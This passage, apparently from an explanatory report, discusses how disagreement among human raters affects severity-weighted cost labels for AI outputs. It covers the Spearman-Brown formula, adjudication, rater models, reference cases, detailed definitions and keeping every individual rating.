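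Applied to the jurors' "shared outrage", the formula shows that groups of 12 agreed closely about punishment but individuals did not. The correlation of 0.89 between juries of 12 implies that a single juror's punishment rating has a reliability of only about 0.40. The formula then predicts 0.95 for juries of 30, close to the 0.97 that the researchers found. Most AI datasets have far fewer than 12 ratings per item.

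Spearman–Brown assumes that raters make independent errors. If all the raters read an incident report that omits an important fact, or are all fooled by a fluent answer, the average converges on the wrong severity as more raters are added. When raters disagree about values, the average converges on a compromise that may match nobody's view, as with the psychiatrists' scores for boundaries.

When weights rise steeply with severity, the result also depends on whether a developer averages the ratings before or after converting them to weights. Suppose minor, serious and catastrophic errors have weights of 1, 10 and 1,000, and two raters call an output minor while a third calls it catastrophic. The median rating is minor, which gives a weight of 1. The average level, rounded to the nearest one, is serious, which gives a weight of 10. Converting each rating to its weight and then averaging gives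 334.

### A second look at the worst ratings

Adjudication is much cheaper than using 18 raters if reviewers concentrate on the items that affect the cost most. Suppose raters in the first example make both mistakes, so the average cost is 1.78 instead of 1.18. A second reviewer then regrades every output that the first rater called serious or catastrophic, which is about 11 in 1,000. If the second reviewer makes mistakes independently at the same rates, and someone settles every dispute correctly, the average falls to about 1.10.

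Regrading only the errors labeled "catastrophic" would correct the false alarms but miss the catastrophes labeled "serious". Regrading the "serious" ones too would still miss any catastrophe that the first rater called minor. Regrading also assumes that the second reviewer judges independently, but a reviewer who can see the first grade may simply accept it, as translators often accepted planted errors.

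Adjudication helps less when raters disagree about values. It produces a single label, but that label may depend on who adjudicates, as in DisaBench. A developer who discards the original ratings also loses any sign that raters disagreed.

### Rater models, reference cases and longer definitions

When different people rate different items, averaging the ratings leaves some bias, much of which a statistical model of each rater can remove. The model uses items rated by several people to estimate how strict each rater is, and perhaps how often they make errors, and then adjusts their ratings. If a rater's ratings vary randomly by about one level, 25 shared items are enough to estimate that rater's bias to within about 0.2 of a level, provided the rest of the panel's average is well established.

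Such a model estimates how much raters differ from one another, not how far they are from the correct severity. If the whole panel is strict, the model uses that strictness as its baseline and the cost constraint stays too tight. Setting the zero point correctly requires reference cases whose severity someone has decided in advance. Reference cases also give raters the common starting number that jurors lacked when they chose dollar amounts. Jurors who saw a case on its own tended to place it nearer the middle of the scale than those who could compare it with others, so showing raters a few mild and severe examples may help them use the whole scale.

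Longer written definitions are another option, but people may not follow them. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) had annotators label 392 conversations using very detailed definitions, including one for harassment that runs to more than 300 lines. The annotators gave yes-or-no labels, not severity levels. Three annotators were not unanimous on whether the user intended harm in 23 of every 1,000 conversations for hate speech, 43 for harassment and 301 for non-violent crime. For non-violent crime, two annotators therefore gave different labels about 20% of the time.

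Three language models given the same definition of non-violent crime disagreed on only 84 conversations per 1,000, so the wording was probably not the only reason the human annotators disagreed. Berlin and Swanda of Cisco found that when a conversation belonged in two neighbouring categories, annotators often chose only one. Annotators also reacted to alarming words without working through the rules. No annotators used a short definition for comparison, so the longer definitions may still have helped.

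### Keeping every rating

Keeping the individual ratings is the only one of these remedies that preserves value disagreement. A cost model could learn to predict how raters would split over an answer, such as two-thirds minor and one-third catastrophic, instead of a single cost. The developer could then change how much weight each rating gets without collecting new labels, or block any answer that more than a certain share of raters would call catastrophic. Choosing that share means deciding whose objections count, and people can challenge that decision more easily when it is explicit than when it is hidden in an average.

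It takes many ratings to detect a minority view. If 10% of people would call an answer catastrophic, a panel of three includes none of them 73% of the time, and it takes 22 raters to have a 90% chance of including at least one. Even then, a single "catastrophic" rating could be a mistake rather than a minority view. Asking that rater for a reason, or for a second rating a few weeks later, would help tell which it is.
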